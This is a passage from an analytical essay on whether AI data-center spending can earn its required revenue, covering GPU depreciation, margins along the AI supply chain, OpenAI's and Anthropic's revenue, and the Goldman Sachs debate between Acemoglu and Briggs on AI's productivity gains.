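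A chip's useful life still matters because not every chip earns that much. Most rentals by value are on longer contracts, many of which date from before the latest rise. High rents also need customers who can afford them. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, pointed out that prices for tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI companies bill their customers, have plunged. From late August to late November, B200 rents rose by 48% while Anthropic's token prices fell by 49%, according to Parekh. A company facing both changes would have to sell almost three times as many tokens per hour of computing to keep rent at the same share of its revenue. Better software can provide some of that increase, but probably not every quarter.

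### When revenue falls every year

A model in which a chip's revenue falls by a fixed percentage each year while its running costs stay the same is more realistic than one with a fixed three-year or six-year life, which assumes that the chip earns a steady income and then nothing. In the more realistic model, the rate of decline determines the chip's economic life.

Let revenue start at R₁ and fall by a fraction d each year, and let running costs be C. Investors earn exactly their required return r over n years if:

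R₁ × [1 − ((1 − d)/(1 + r))^n] / (r + d) = K + C × [1 − (1 + r)^−n] / r

The left side is today's value of all the revenue, and the right side is the investment plus today's value of the running costs. For $100 billion of chips that cost $23 billion a year to run and wear out after six years, a 10% return requires:

| Fall in revenue per year | Revenue needed in the first year | Revenue in the last year of use | Years in use |
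|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $46 billion | $46 billion | Six |
| 10% | $57 billion | $34 billion | Six |
| 20% | $70 billion | $23 billion | Six |
| 30% | $83 billion | $28 billion | Four |
| 40% | $94 billion | $34 billion | Three |

If revenue falls by 20% a year, the chips need to earn 53% more in their first year than if revenue stayed level. By the sixth year they only just cover their running costs, so they stop being worth running at the same time as they wear out. If revenue falls by 30% a year, the owner is better off financially switching them off after four years, even though they still work.

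Straight-line depreciation can hide this decline, because it charges the same $16.7 billion every year. Suppose the chips bring in $50 billion in their first year. After running costs and depreciation, the owner reports a profit of about $10 billion, which looks like a 10% return. If revenue then falls by 20% a year, the chips stop covering their running costs after four years. By then they have generated $56 billion in cash after running costs, $44 billion less than their purchase price.

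Even an owner who earned the required $70 billion in the first year would have misleading accounts. After three years the chips would still be on the books at $50 billion, while their remaining cash earnings would be worth only $17 billion. The owner would report profits for three years and losses for the next three.

A company that keeps buying more chips can put off those losses for years. If its purchases grow by 70% a year, roughly the hyperscalers' recent rate, more than two thirds of its equipment was bought in the last two years, and chips earn the most when they are new. It needs 23% more revenue than the level-income formula gives. A company that buys the same amount every year for six years needs slightly less than the formula gives, $260 billion a year instead of $276 billion, because the higher income from its newest chips offsets the lower income from its oldest. Falling rents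 therefore barely change Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate for mature data centers, but they raise the revenue that companies should be earning now, during the boom.

The GB300 contracts suggest that revenue will fall by about 20% a year. Nishball and colleagues expect a cloud company that rents out a chip for one year at a time to average slightly more than the $4.00 of a six-year contract, as compensation for the extra risk. A rent that starts at $6.75 and falls by 20% a year averages $4.15 over six years.

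Nvidia has also begun to guarantee some cloud companies a minimum rent, typically for six years. In an example from Nishball and colleagues, the guaranteed rent starts at $3.68 and averages $2.36, which implies a fall of about 18% a year. Nvidia profits from the chips it sells this way, so it has reason to be generous, but it would have to pay if rents collapsed. At the guaranteed rents, the cloud company would roughly get its money back.

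Actual rental prices for old chips have fallen at a similar rate. The median advertised rent for the pre-2020 GPUs that Sarı tracks dropped from $1.77 in October 2024 to $1.06 in November 2026, or 22% a year, even during a shortage. The 22% figure is rough because the mix of machines on offer changes from month to month.

Returns can be excellent even if rents fall 20% a year. Nishball and colleagues expected rents to decline, but calculated that a cloud company renting out GB300s for one year at a time, without a guarantee, could still earn as much as 40.7% a year because the starting rent would be so high.

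### Five or six years, with falling income

The evidence supports an economic life of five or six years, with revenue falling by around 20% a year. A three-year life is hard to reconcile with the H100, which came out more than four years ago and rents for more than it did in late 2025. The simplest version of the formula assumes constant income for six years, which is also hard to defend, since even lenders who take these chips as collateral don't count on it.

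Most lenders want a five-year contract backed by a hyperscaler and are almost entirely unwilling to lend without one, according to Nishball and colleagues. American data center leases used to run for 10 to 15 years, but hyperscalers now ask landlords for shorter first terms because the equipment typically lasts four to six years, Fortune reported.

Confidence should be high that chips will earn money for four years, as the H100 already has, and much lower for the fifth and sixth years. The H100 spent its fourth year in a shortage that few people predicted. Chips bought in 2026 cost more, are far more numerous, and will compete with everything companies install over the next five years. JPMorgan estimated in June that shipments of AI chips would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. If H100 rents stay above $2 through that increase, a six-year life will look safe. If they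 fall back below $1.70 while data centers are short of power, many owners will replace the chips before their accounting lives end.

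## Margins, double counting and the AI revenue that has arrived

People who use AI ultimately pay the rent on an H100, but two or three companies may take a share before the money reaches the chip's owner. The larger those shares, the more money users have to spend to pay for a data center.

### Where a customer's $100 goes

Suppose a law firm pays $100 for software that reviews contracts. The application company that sells the software has no AI model of its own, so it pays a model developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic every time the software runs. The model developer rents chips from a cloud provider, which bought them from Nvidia.

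We assume that the application company passes on half of what it receives. For the model developer's share, Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile based on the company's stock market filing, reports that Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, or 58% of its $17.0 billion revenue. As a guide to the cloud provider's costs, CoreWeave's 2025 prospectus shows that running costs took roughly 40% of its revenue in 2024.

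If investors want a 10% return and the assets last as long as Van Nieuwerburgh assumes, about two thirds of the remaining cash repays the cost of equipment and buildings, and the other third is the investors' return. According to Dwarkesh's *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, Nvidia was earning about $100 billion on $200 billion of sales in 2025, so it keeps about half of what it receives.

| Company | Receives | Pays to the next company | Has left |
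|---|---|---|---|
| Application company | $100 | $50 | $50 for staff, marketing and profit |
| Model developer | $50 | $29 | $21 for researchers, sales and profit |
| Cloud provider | $29 | $10 | $13 for electricity, staff and buildings, $6 for investors |
| Chip maker | $10 | – | $5 for manufacturing and other costs, $5 profit |

The cloud provider pays Nvidia long before the law firm pays anyone, so the $10 reimburses the provider for an earlier purchase. Only about $17 of the $100 is available to repay the cost of the data center and give its investors a return. If the law firm bought directly from the model developer, that amount would be $35.

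With Van Nieuwerburgh's mixture of equipment and buildings, $100 billion of investment must bring in about $19 billion of cash a year for a 10% return. That cash requires very different sales at each stage:

| Whose sales | Share available to pay for the data center | Annual required revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Data center owner with Goldman's low running costs | 93% | $21 billion |
| GPU cloud with CoreWeave's running costs | 60% | $32 billion |
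| Model developer that spends 58% of revenue on computing | 35% | $56 billion |
| Application company that passes on half | 17% | $111 billion |

### Which margin each estimate uses

Using the wrong margin can more than double the estimate of required revenue, even when everyone counts the same company's sales. In the earlier example of $100 billion of chips, the operating cash margin was 50%, but operating profit after six-year depreciation was $6.3 billion, or 14% of revenue. If $20 billion of the $23 billion of running costs are direct costs of providing the service, the gross margin after depreciation is 20%.

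The chips need to bring in $23 billion of cash a year. Dividing that by the operating cash margin gives the correct required revenue of $46 billion. Dividing by the gross margin gives $114 billion, and dividing by the operating profit margin gives $167 billion, but both of these figures count the cost of the chips twice.

Gross margin means something different for a model developer that rents its chips, because the computing bill it subtracts from revenue is the money data center owners receive. If Anthropic cut that bill from 58% to 40% of revenue, its gross margin would rise, but customers would have to spend $81 billion a year instead of $56 billion to pay for the same $100 billion of data centers. The company might need fewer data centers for the same sales, but someone would still have to pay for those already built.

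The published estimates differ in both respects:

| Estimate | Margin | Whose revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Cahn | 50%, shared by the cloud provider and the AI company | Final customers' spending |
| Van Nieuwerburgh | 50% operating cash margin | Data center owners' sales |
| Goldman Sachs | Adds costs to after-tax profit, which implies a 93% operating cash margin | Data center owners' sales |
| JPMorgan | None given | Unclear, and closer to profit than to sales |
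| Bain | None, since it uses four dollars of revenue per dollar of capital spending | A cloud provider's ratio, but mostly final customers' spending |

Dwarkesh set a much lower requirement in 2025, when American AI capital spending was about $400 billion a year. He wrote that the data centers under construction had to generate $400 billion in revenue over their lifetime for AI not to be a bubble in the short term. That would only cover the capital spending, with nothing left for electricity, staff or a return.

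Cahn's 50% margin looks optimistic for sales by model developers. At the 35% in the table, his $1.5 trillion becomes $2.1 trillion, still without a required return. Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate rises to $5.38 trillion at a similar margin of one-third. Goldman's $475 billion a year is the amount the owners need to collect. If it all came from model developers with Anthropic's cost structure, the developers' customers would have to spend about $820 billion a year.

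### Margins at cloud providers and GPU clouds

Before the AI boom, ordinary cloud computing had operating cash margins close to the 50% that several analysts assume. AWS's operating margin after depreciation was 26% in the third quarter of 2022, according to Activant Capital's *AI Infrastructure* (2026). If a mature cloud company steadily spends a quarter of its revenue on capital equipment, as in Bain's ratio, depreciation also takes about a quarter of revenue, and adding it back gives an operating cash margin of about 51%.

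More recent profits are harder to interpret because the largest cloud companies also sell many other products. Microsoft's operating income was $45.9 billion on revenue of $92.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026). That 50% operating margin includes Windows and Office, which need far fewer chips per dollar of sales than AI does.

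CoreWeave is a cleaner example. Its operating cash margin was about 60% in 2024. Depreciation reduced that to an operating margin of 17%, and interest on its debt turned the profit into a loss. GPU rents have risen since, which should help companies that rent out GPUs by the hour. Goldman's 93% is far above what CoreWeave achieved, although a hyperscaler may have lower overheads and cheaper power.

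### OpenAI's losses and Anthropic's computing bill

OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, according to accounts that the writer Ed Zitron obtained and capefearadvisors summarized in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The operating loss was 160% of revenue. The adjusted loss fell from 150% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 to 109% in the third, but grew in dollars from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*.

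Anthropic is much closer to covering its costs. Some of the quarterly figures below are worked out from totals and ratios in Sacra's profile and in Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*:

| Quarter | Revenue | Spending on computing | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | $2.0 billion | about $3.0 billion | nearly 150% |
| January–March 2026 | $4.7 billion | about $3.4 billion | 72% |
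| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 48% |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 58% |

The share rose in the third quarter because Anthropic bought $5 billion of expensive short-term computing. That turned an operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million, as Rijo reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). Anthropic also publishes an adjusted operating margin, which excludes charitable contributions and employees' share awards and was 15% that quarter.

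These figures don't give Anthropic's gross margin, because they include computing for research as well as for customers. Before the public filing, PitchBook (2026) estimated a gross margin of about 44% for the second quarter. That now looks low. A 44% margin would mean direct costs of about 56% of revenue, but all computing, including research, took only 48%, so other direct costs would have had to be at least 8% of revenue.

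Anthropic has also committed to spend $69.8 billion on computing in the 12 months after September 2026, 77% more than its annualized third-quarter computing bill. To keep computing at 58% of revenue, it would need about $120 billion of revenue in those 12 months. Its commitments through 2030 total $447.5 billion, or about $105 billion a year, which would require average annual revenue of about $180 billion at the same share. Williams (2026) likewise concluded in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* that annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars for the company to recoup this spending.

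### Ten dollars of spending reported as sixteen

If a model developer earns $10 from a customer and pays $6 of it to a cloud provider, the two companies report $16 of revenue between them, although the customer spent only $10. In the law firm example, the four companies report $189 of revenue from a $100 sale.

Sales through partners complicate the count further. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic has committed to spending more than $100 billion with Amazon over a decade, and that AWS sells Claude to its own customers. Suppose a customer pays AWS $10 for Claude. Anthropic counts all $10 as revenue. If AWS keeps $2 for making the sale and charges Anthropic $6 for computing, AWS has $8 of revenue from the same $10, and the two companies' revenues add up to $18.

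Dina noted that OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales, so its revenue understates what customers pay. In *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, Futurum Group expected American regulators to examine which method Anthropic used. Counting the full $10 is better for a comparison with required revenue, as long as nobody adds AWS's share again. OpenAI also owes Microsoft 20% of its revenue through 2030, according to The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion*, and that money appears in both companies' sales.

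The right revenue total depends on which estimate of required revenue it is being compared with. Cahn's and Bain's estimates should be compared with final customers' spending, with each dollar counted once. Van Nieuwerburgh's and Goldman's should be compared with what data center owners collect, including rent from model developers. Comparing Goldman's $475 billion with OpenAI's and Anthropic's sales would mix the two measures.

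Data center owners can collect more from AI companies than those companies' customers have spent. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, which was more than OpenAI received from all its customers. Investors covered the difference, and they will stop if they lose confidence. Cloud revenue is therefore weak evidence that customers will pay for the buildout. Deutsche Bank forecast in December 2025 that OpenAI would earn $345 billion from 2024 to 2029 and spend $488 billion on computing, according to Commercial Observer's *Data Centers Continue to Vacuum Up the Investment Dollars*. On that forecast, investors would have to cover the shortfall for years.

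### Advertising, savings and research

Some chips bring in revenue that isn't labelled as AI. At 39 cents per dollar invested, Meta's planned spending for 2026 requires about $55 billion of revenue a year, most of it from advertising. Someone counting only AI subscriptions and model sales would find almost none of this revenue at Meta and conclude that nearly all of it was missing.

Meta's revenue in the third quarter was 26% higher than a year earlier, an increase of about $53 billion at an annual rate. AI surely didn't cause all of that growth, and nobody outside the company can say how much it caused. Activant Capital attributed a 10% rise in Meta's advertising prices in late 2025 to AI and valued the rise at about $16 billion a year. This probably overstates AI's effect, since advertising prices also rise when advertisers have more to spend.

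Each dollar of extra advertising revenue may also support more data center spending than a dollar of model sales. Better targeting needs more computing but few extra salespeople, and Meta doesn't have to pay a model developer. If nearly all of the $16 billion is available for computing, it can pay for as much computing as $28 billion of sales would at a company that spends 58% of its revenue on computing.

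Google and Meta together earn about $400 billion a year from advertising, so a 1% improvement is worth $4 billion. Activant Capital also cites a 10% increase in Google searches of the kinds that show AI summaries, and more than $10 billion in extra sales that Amazon expects from its shopping assistant. Amazon's extra sales are mostly of goods it has to buy or deliver, so only a small part of the $10 billion could pay for chips. Activant added up such benefits and estimated that the large technology companies already earned a return of more than 10% on their AI spending. The estimate assumes a 40% operating margin and comes from a venture capital firm that invests in technology companies.

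Cost savings can pay for chips too, if the company that saves the money also owns the chips. If Microsoft avoids $1 billion of wages by running AI in its own data centers, it keeps $1 billion of cash, as much as it would earn from $2 billion of sales at a 50% margin. If a bank saves $1 billion by using Microsoft's AI, only the bank's payments to Microsoft can go toward the chips.

A company's own research brings in no cash until customers pay for the resulting model, so it is correct to leave it out of current revenue. If a third of a company's chips are used for research, each of the others must bring in 50% more revenue to cover the cost of all of them than if all the chips served customers.

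### What customers pay for AI now

OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of the AI revenue that anyone can identify. Their earned revenue, meaning sales over a period that has ended, is well below their run-rates:

| | Earned in 2025 | Earned January–September 2026 | Third quarter at an annual rate | Latest run-rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $13.1 billion | about $22.4 billion | $40 billion | about $50 billion (end of November) |
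| Anthropic | $4.6 billion | $33.2 billion | $68 billion | about $80 billion (end of October, estimated by Sacra) |
| Together | $17.7 billion | about $55.6 billion | $108 billion | about $130 billion |

OpenAI's nine-month figure includes about $5.7 billion for the first quarter, worked back from its growth of 18% in the second.

A run-rate can greatly overstate what a fast-growing company has earned. Anthropic ended 2025 with a run-rate of $9 billion, according to InterCapital, but its revenue for the year was about half that. The two measures are closer when growth slows. In August 2026 Anthropic's run-rate was above $65 billion (Axios, *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO*, 2026), and its third-quarter revenue was $68 billion when annualized.

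Growth has slowed at both companies. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, partly because price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue nearly tripled from a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). But its run-rate then stayed at about $50 billion for two months, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its projections, as EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

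Application companies add little to total customer spending on AI. The Decoder reported that The Information counted about $80 billion of run-rate revenue at 34 AI startups around May 2026, with 89% of it at OpenAI and Anthropic. The other 32 had about $9 billion. If they paid half of that to model developers, they added only $4–5 billion beyond the model developers' own revenue. The count left out GPU clouds and listed companies, according to Hwang, a reporter at DigitalToday, so it doesn't include Microsoft's or Google's AI products.

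The cloud companies' own AI sales are the most uncertain part of the total. Revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, rose 48% from a year earlier to $33.2 billion in the third quarter, an increase of about $43 billion at an annual rate. That increase includes sales of ordinary computing and rent paid by model developers, whose customers' spending is already in the table. In January, Activant Capital estimated Azure's AI sales at an annual rate of only about $12 billion.

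Tunguz estimates total AI revenue at roughly $150 billion a year. Subtracting OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue at their third-quarter pace leaves about $40 billion for everything else. That seems plausible for application companies, big technology companies' AI products and customers who run their own models in the cloud. The $40 billion could easily be wrong by $20 billion, and it leaves out advertising gains and internal savings.

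### Revenue since 2023 against Sequoia's estimates

OpenAI and Anthropic took in about $78 billion in revenue from the start of 2023 to September 2026. Less than $5 billion of that came in 2023 and 2024, based on the $1 billion and $3.4 billion that Sequoia's essays gave for OpenAI and about $0.4 billion for Anthropic in 2024. The Anthropic figure is derived from the twelvefold growth in 2025 that Dina (2026) reported in *'We must pay Google the difference'*. More than 70% of the $78 billion came in the first nine months of 2026. If the ratio of other AI revenue to theirs was always the same as in Tunguz's total, customers have spent about $110 billion altogether.

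Suppose that the chips behind each of Cahn's estimates started work at the end of the year in which companies bought them, and should earn the same amount in each of six years:

| Chips bought in | Lifetime required revenue | Due by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $200 billion | $92 billion |
| 2024 | $600 billion | $175 billion |
| 2025 | $840 billion | $105 billion |
| Total | $1.64 trillion | $372 billion |

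The $110 billion that customers have spent is about 40% of what the 2023 and 2024 purchases alone should have earned by now. The true share is lower, because chips bought in 2025 and 2026 earned part of that money. The $110 billion is about 30% of the requirement for all three years. Using Nvidia's actual sales for each year instead of its run-rates would reduce the requirement, and counting advertising gains would add to the revenue, but together these changes would probably not close a gap of more than $250 billion.

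The warning in Sequoia's essays was therefore justified, and the revenue took even longer to arrive than the essays assumed. The 2023 essay assumed $71 billion of annual AI revenue for the industry, and the 2024 essay implied about $100 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic together earned around $1 billion in 2023 and $4 billion in 2024, and didn't reach an annual pace of $100 billion until the third quarter of 2026. The essays' assumptions about Microsoft, Google, Meta and the others could only have been right if they included a great deal of extra advertising revenue.

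The companies that bought the chips have survived the delay in revenue so far. Owners of H100s could rent them out throughout this period, partly because investors in model developers paid for computing that customers' spending didn't cover. OpenAI still depends on its investors, but Anthropic has begun to rely less on its own. Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of 2026.

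The shortfall so far doesn't prove that the purchases were a mistake, because most of the required revenue isn't due yet. AI revenue of $150 billion a year would exceed the $133 billion that the 2023 and 2024 chips need, though the 2025 chips raise the requirement to $273 billion. To reach the $3.14 trillion that Cahn's four estimates require by the end of 2032, AI revenue would have to average about $485 billion a year from October 2026. That is a little more than three times the current level, and it would still give investors no return. OpenAI and Anthropic brought in three times as much in the first nine months of 2026 as in all of 2025, so another tripling is easy to imagine, but OpenAI's two months of flat revenue are a reason not to assume it.

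## The Goldman Sachs debate: starting from the benefits

Goldman Sachs' widely quoted *Gen AI: Too Much Spend, Too Little Benefit?* (June 2024) started from the benefits that economists and analysts expected from AI and compared them with about $1 trillion of planned spending. Unlike Cahn and Bain, the contributors did not calculate how much revenue the spending would require.

Some readers took the report as purely sceptical. 404 Media's headline described AI as "overhyped, wildly expensive, and unreliable", close to the view of one contributor, Jim Covello, Goldman's head of global equity research. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu was also doubtful. But Goldman's economist Joseph Briggs and its analysts Kash Rangan and Eric Sheridan expected the spending to pay off.

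### Acemoglu's multiplication

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) estimated how much AI would raise American productivity over ten years. If AI works by making particular tasks cheaper, the gain for the whole economy is roughly the share of tasks affected times the average saving on each. He derived this formula from Hulten's theorem, a standard result in economics.

| Step | Value | Basis |
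|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI could affect | 19.9% of all tasks | A study by Eloundou and colleagues |
| Share of those worth automating within ten years | 23% | A study of computer vision by Thompson and colleagues |
| Tasks that AI will affect | 4.6% of all tasks | 19.9% × 23% |
| Saving in labor costs on each task | 27% | Average of two studies of workers using AI |
| Gain in total factor productivity | 0.66% | After allowing for costs other than labor |
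| The same, with smaller gains on hard tasks | 0.53% | Acemoglu's adjustment |
| Gain in GDP | 0.9% | Includes extra investment |

Total factor productivity is output per unit of labor and capital combined. Multiplying 4.6% by 27% gives 1.2%. The productivity gain is about half of that because labor is only part of what a task costs. GDP rises by more than productivity because companies that replace workers with machines have to buy the machines.

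The 23% figure has the weakest basis. It comes from a study of systems that interpret images, and Acemoglu applied it to everything generative AI can do. Adding another use to a language model that already serves millions of customers may cost much less. Briggs similarly argued that applications would cost very little to deploy once developed.

The 27% average saving is also open to question. Acemoglu left out a third study, in which programmers using AI saved 56%, because the programming task was unusually simple. Including it would raise the average to 36% and the productivity gain from 0.53% to about 0.7%. The gain would still be small, so his pessimism doesn't depend on leaving the study out.

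It doesn't come from the formula either. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in 2024 and reached a very different conclusion, as MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* points out. Even the first input depends on the definition of exposure. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) applies Acemoglu's framework to newer studies and counts a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities.

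### Why Briggs's estimate is 17 times larger

Briggs took a similar approach but assumed that AI would eventually automate 25% of all work tasks and raise labor productivity by 15%. He converted that into a gain in total factor productivity of 9.2%, against Acemoglu's 0.53%, and then broke down the difference:

| | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu's estimate | 0.5 |
| AI could affect more tasks | 0.3 |
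| Companies automate all of those tasks, not only the 23% | 4.3 |
| Larger cost savings | 0.9 |
| Workers who keep their jobs produce more | 0.8 |
| Displaced workers find new jobs, and new kinds of work appear | 2.4 |
| Briggs's estimate | 9.2 |

About half of the gap comes from the share of tasks worth automating. The exact contribution depends on the order of the steps, because the inputs are multiplied together. Dropping the 23% from Acemoglu's calculation raises his result only to 2.3%, while applying it to Briggs's would cut 9.2% to 2.1%. Briggs averaged over different orders to get the figures in the table.

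Much of this disagreement is about timing. Briggs's 9.2% is for an economy that has fully adopted AI, and he was "very sympathetic" to the argument that many tasks might not be worth automating within ten years. He expected AI to have added 6.1% to GDP by 2034, about seven times Acemoglu's 0.9%. That gap is much smaller than the one between their productivity estimates. Acemoglu agreed that they differed more over when the benefits would arrive than over whether they would.

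If most of the benefits Briggs forecasts arrive after 2034, they will come too late to recoup the cost of chips bought in 2024 or 2026. Briggs could therefore be right about AI's long-run value even if the first trillion dollars of spending loses money.

The second-largest difference is whether AI will create new kinds of work. Briggs cited research by David Autor and colleagues showing that 60% of American workers have occupations that didn't exist in 1940. Acemoglu replied that creating new work was "not a law of nature" and depended on which technologies people chose to develop. The historical record supports Briggs's view that new work will appear, but that change took 80 years, so it doesn't help much in predicting the next ten.

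### The same estimates two years later

Neither economist has changed his estimate much. In June 2026, Acemoglu still expected a productivity gain of about 0.55% over a decade, with AI profitably automating about 5% of tasks, according to *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026). His GDP figure was slightly higher, at 1–1.5%. In January, Briggs and his colleague Sarah Dong still used figures of 25% of work hours and a 15% rise in labor productivity, according to Fortune (2026).

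Acemoglu's figures have stayed the same, which is surprising because his inputs come from studies of AI as it was around 2023. He told the Washington Post, in an interview quoted by MIT News, that there was "an acceleration" around the end of 2025 and that AI agents were much better at coding and other simple cognitive tasks. If so, the share of tasks worth automating, the saving on each, or both should have gone up. He defends his figures by arguing that most studies of AI and productivity cover easy, well-defined tasks that don't represent the economy, and that very large gains would need something close to artificial general intelligence.

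Data on how people use AI don't settle the argument. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, surveyed American workers about individual tasks and found that adoption was "widespread but shallow". Workers use AI in many occupations and for many tasks, but in most of those occupations and tasks, fewer than half of workers use it. Acemoglu can point to the number of workers who don't use AI, and Briggs can point to the number of tasks it has already reached. Workers may also use AI for tasks that it can't automate at a profit.

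Productivity statistics show little effect from AI so far. American output per hour grew at an annual rate of 1.8% in the last quarter of 2025, but in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, Frey (2026) noted that a measure that removes the effect of working people and machines harder rose only 0.2% over the year. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) attributed the recent pickup in productivity mostly to causes that predate generative AI, and found that most firms used AI little or not at all. These findings count against predictions of a quick boom, but they don't contradict Briggs, since Goldman Sachs never expected AI to affect GDP noticeably before 2027.

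AI companies' sales may be a better test. Goldman estimates that $581 billion of AI investment is 1.8% of American GDP, which implies an economy of about $32 trillion. The 0.53% gain Acemoglu predicted would therefore be worth about $170 billion a year, and he didn't expect all of it until 2034. Customers worldwide already spend roughly $150 billion a year on AI. Some of them are consumers and many are outside the United States, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But if American companies' spending on AI triples again, they must either be saving more than Acemoglu predicted or paying for savings they don't get. He allowed for the second possibility in 2024, saying that some firms would overestimate their savings from AI.

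### "What $1tn problem will AI solve?"

Covello argued that AI would have to solve extremely valuable problems to justify the more than $1 trillion companies were going to spend on AI infrastructure, and he didn't think it could. Earlier technologies, he said, had replaced something expensive with something cheap. Amazon could undercut Barnes & Noble from the start because it didn't have to pay for bookshops. AI, by contrast, was replacing low-wage jobs with "tremendously costly technology". His team had found that AI could update the historical data in the team's company models faster than people could, but at six times the cost.

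He also doubted that the cost would fall far enough. Chips became cheaper in the past because Intel had competitors, whereas Nvidia had almost none. He compared Nvidia with ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, whose prices had risen from tens of millions of dollars to hundreds of millions over 20 years.

His question is hard to answer because it compares a one-time investment with a problem of unstated size. Van Nieuwerburgh's assumptions imply 39 cents of annual revenue per dollar invested, so $1 trillion of investment would need about $390 billion of revenue a year. Many ordinary uses of AI could together bring in that much, even if none of them solved a trillion-dollar problem.

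Rangan answered the point about costs with the example of a Sun Microsystems server, which cost $64,000 in 1997. Within three years, cheaper chips and free software could do the same job for a fiftieth of the price. He expected AI to follow the order of earlier computing booms, with infrastructure first, then platforms and finally applications, so he wasn't surprised that nobody had found the "killer application" yet. He was also reassured that rich, established companies were leading the spending, whereas those leading it in the late 1990s had lacked the money or customers to survive a mistake.

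Sheridan measured capital spending against revenue rather than in dollars. Cloud companies were putting a little over 30% of their cloud revenue into capital spending, and for the technology industry as a whole he saw nothing very different from earlier booms. But he said the returns would have to be "outsized" if spending continued at that rate for several years. He also warned that returns could take a long time to arrive, as they did in the first internet boom. The Netscape browser appeared in the mid-1990s, but returns on capital didn't turn positive until the late 2000s or early 2010s, a delay that would outlast two generations of AI chips.

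Brook Dane, a portfolio manager at Goldman Sachs' asset management arm, was another optimist whose view also came with conditions. He said in a follow-up interview that "we're massively overspending" if AI ended up doing only coding and customer service, and he wanted to see more profound uses within 12 to 18 months.

### What happened to the predictions

Covello has been open about his mistakes. In Goldman Sachs' *The AI Investment Boom* (2026), a podcast recorded that May, he said consumers had adopted AI far faster than he expected and that the technology had made "incredible progress". Goldman Sachs' *Will the Corporate Investment in AI Pay Off?* (2026) cites a Stanford estimate that generative AI reached 53% adoption within three years, well ahead of the personal computer and the internet at the same stage. In 2024 Covello rejected the idea that AI would be the most important invention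 of people's lifetimes. By August 2026 he thought it could be one of the most transformative, according to Goldman Sachs' *Understanding the AI Investment Landscape* (2026).

He also wrongly expected the hyperscalers to cut capital spending if their shares did badly for long enough. Their shares lagged, but they raised spending anyway. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) puts worldwide AI investment for that year alone at about the amount that in 2024 had seemed very large for several years of spending.

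That increase also undermines Sheridan's comparison with earlier booms. Microsoft's planned capital spending for 2026 is 46% of its revenue at the third quarter's pace. That is a share of everything Microsoft sells, including Windows and Office, while Sheridan's 30% was a share of cloud revenue alone. (Sheridan's team has since done the calculation that was missing in 2024, and put the revenue that six companies need at about $475 billion a year.)

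Covello still thinks the economics of AI are bad, and that "we've gotten further away" from making money on it. Most consumers use free versions, so businesses have to provide the revenue, and he believes many businesses are losing more money on AI than they were two years ago. Chip makers are thriving "at the economic expense of everybody above them in the chain", which he had never seen in 16 years of covering the industry.

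The evidence for this is mixed. The best-known study of businesses, from MIT, found that 95% of organizations had no return on their AI pilots (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘At some point you’ve got to make money’*). But many pilots would fail with any new technology. Covello also cites surveys in which workers see less benefit from AI than their executives expected, though he notes that executives have investments to defend and workers may fear for their jobs.

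The hyperscalers' shrinking free cash flow is even weaker evidence of poor returns, because fast growth uses up cash even when every purchase pays off. Suppose a company buys 70% more equipment every year, and the equipment lasts five years and returns 20% a year. The company would take in only about 44 cents from old equipment for each dollar it spent on new equipment. Covello's colleagues on Sheridan's team think the hyperscalers' returns are already good.

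Covello was right that chips would stay expensive. *Tracking Trillions* (Lee and Greenbaum, 2026) reports that Nvidia still earns a gross margin of roughly 75% on its data center chips, and GPU rents rose during 2026. But he was wrong about the price of AI's output, which has fallen quickly. A task that cost six times as much with AI as with a person in 2024 may well be cheaper with AI now, unless an agent uses many more tokens to do it.

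Falling prices answer Covello's objection for customers, but they make it harder for sellers to earn the required revenue. In Lee and Greenbaum's baseline scenario, companies will have invested about $6 trillion by the end of 2030. At 39 cents of annual revenue per dollar invested, that requires about $2.3 trillion a year, roughly 16 times what customers spend on AI today. Jim Schneider, a Goldman Sachs analyst, expects the world to use 24 times as many tokens in 2030 as in 2026. Sellers could then earn the required revenue only if average revenue per token fell by no more than about a third over those four years. Anthropic's token prices fell by more than that between August and November 2026. Either token use will have to grow much faster than Schneider expects, or prices will have to fall more slowly.

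### Why a gain in GDP isn't revenue

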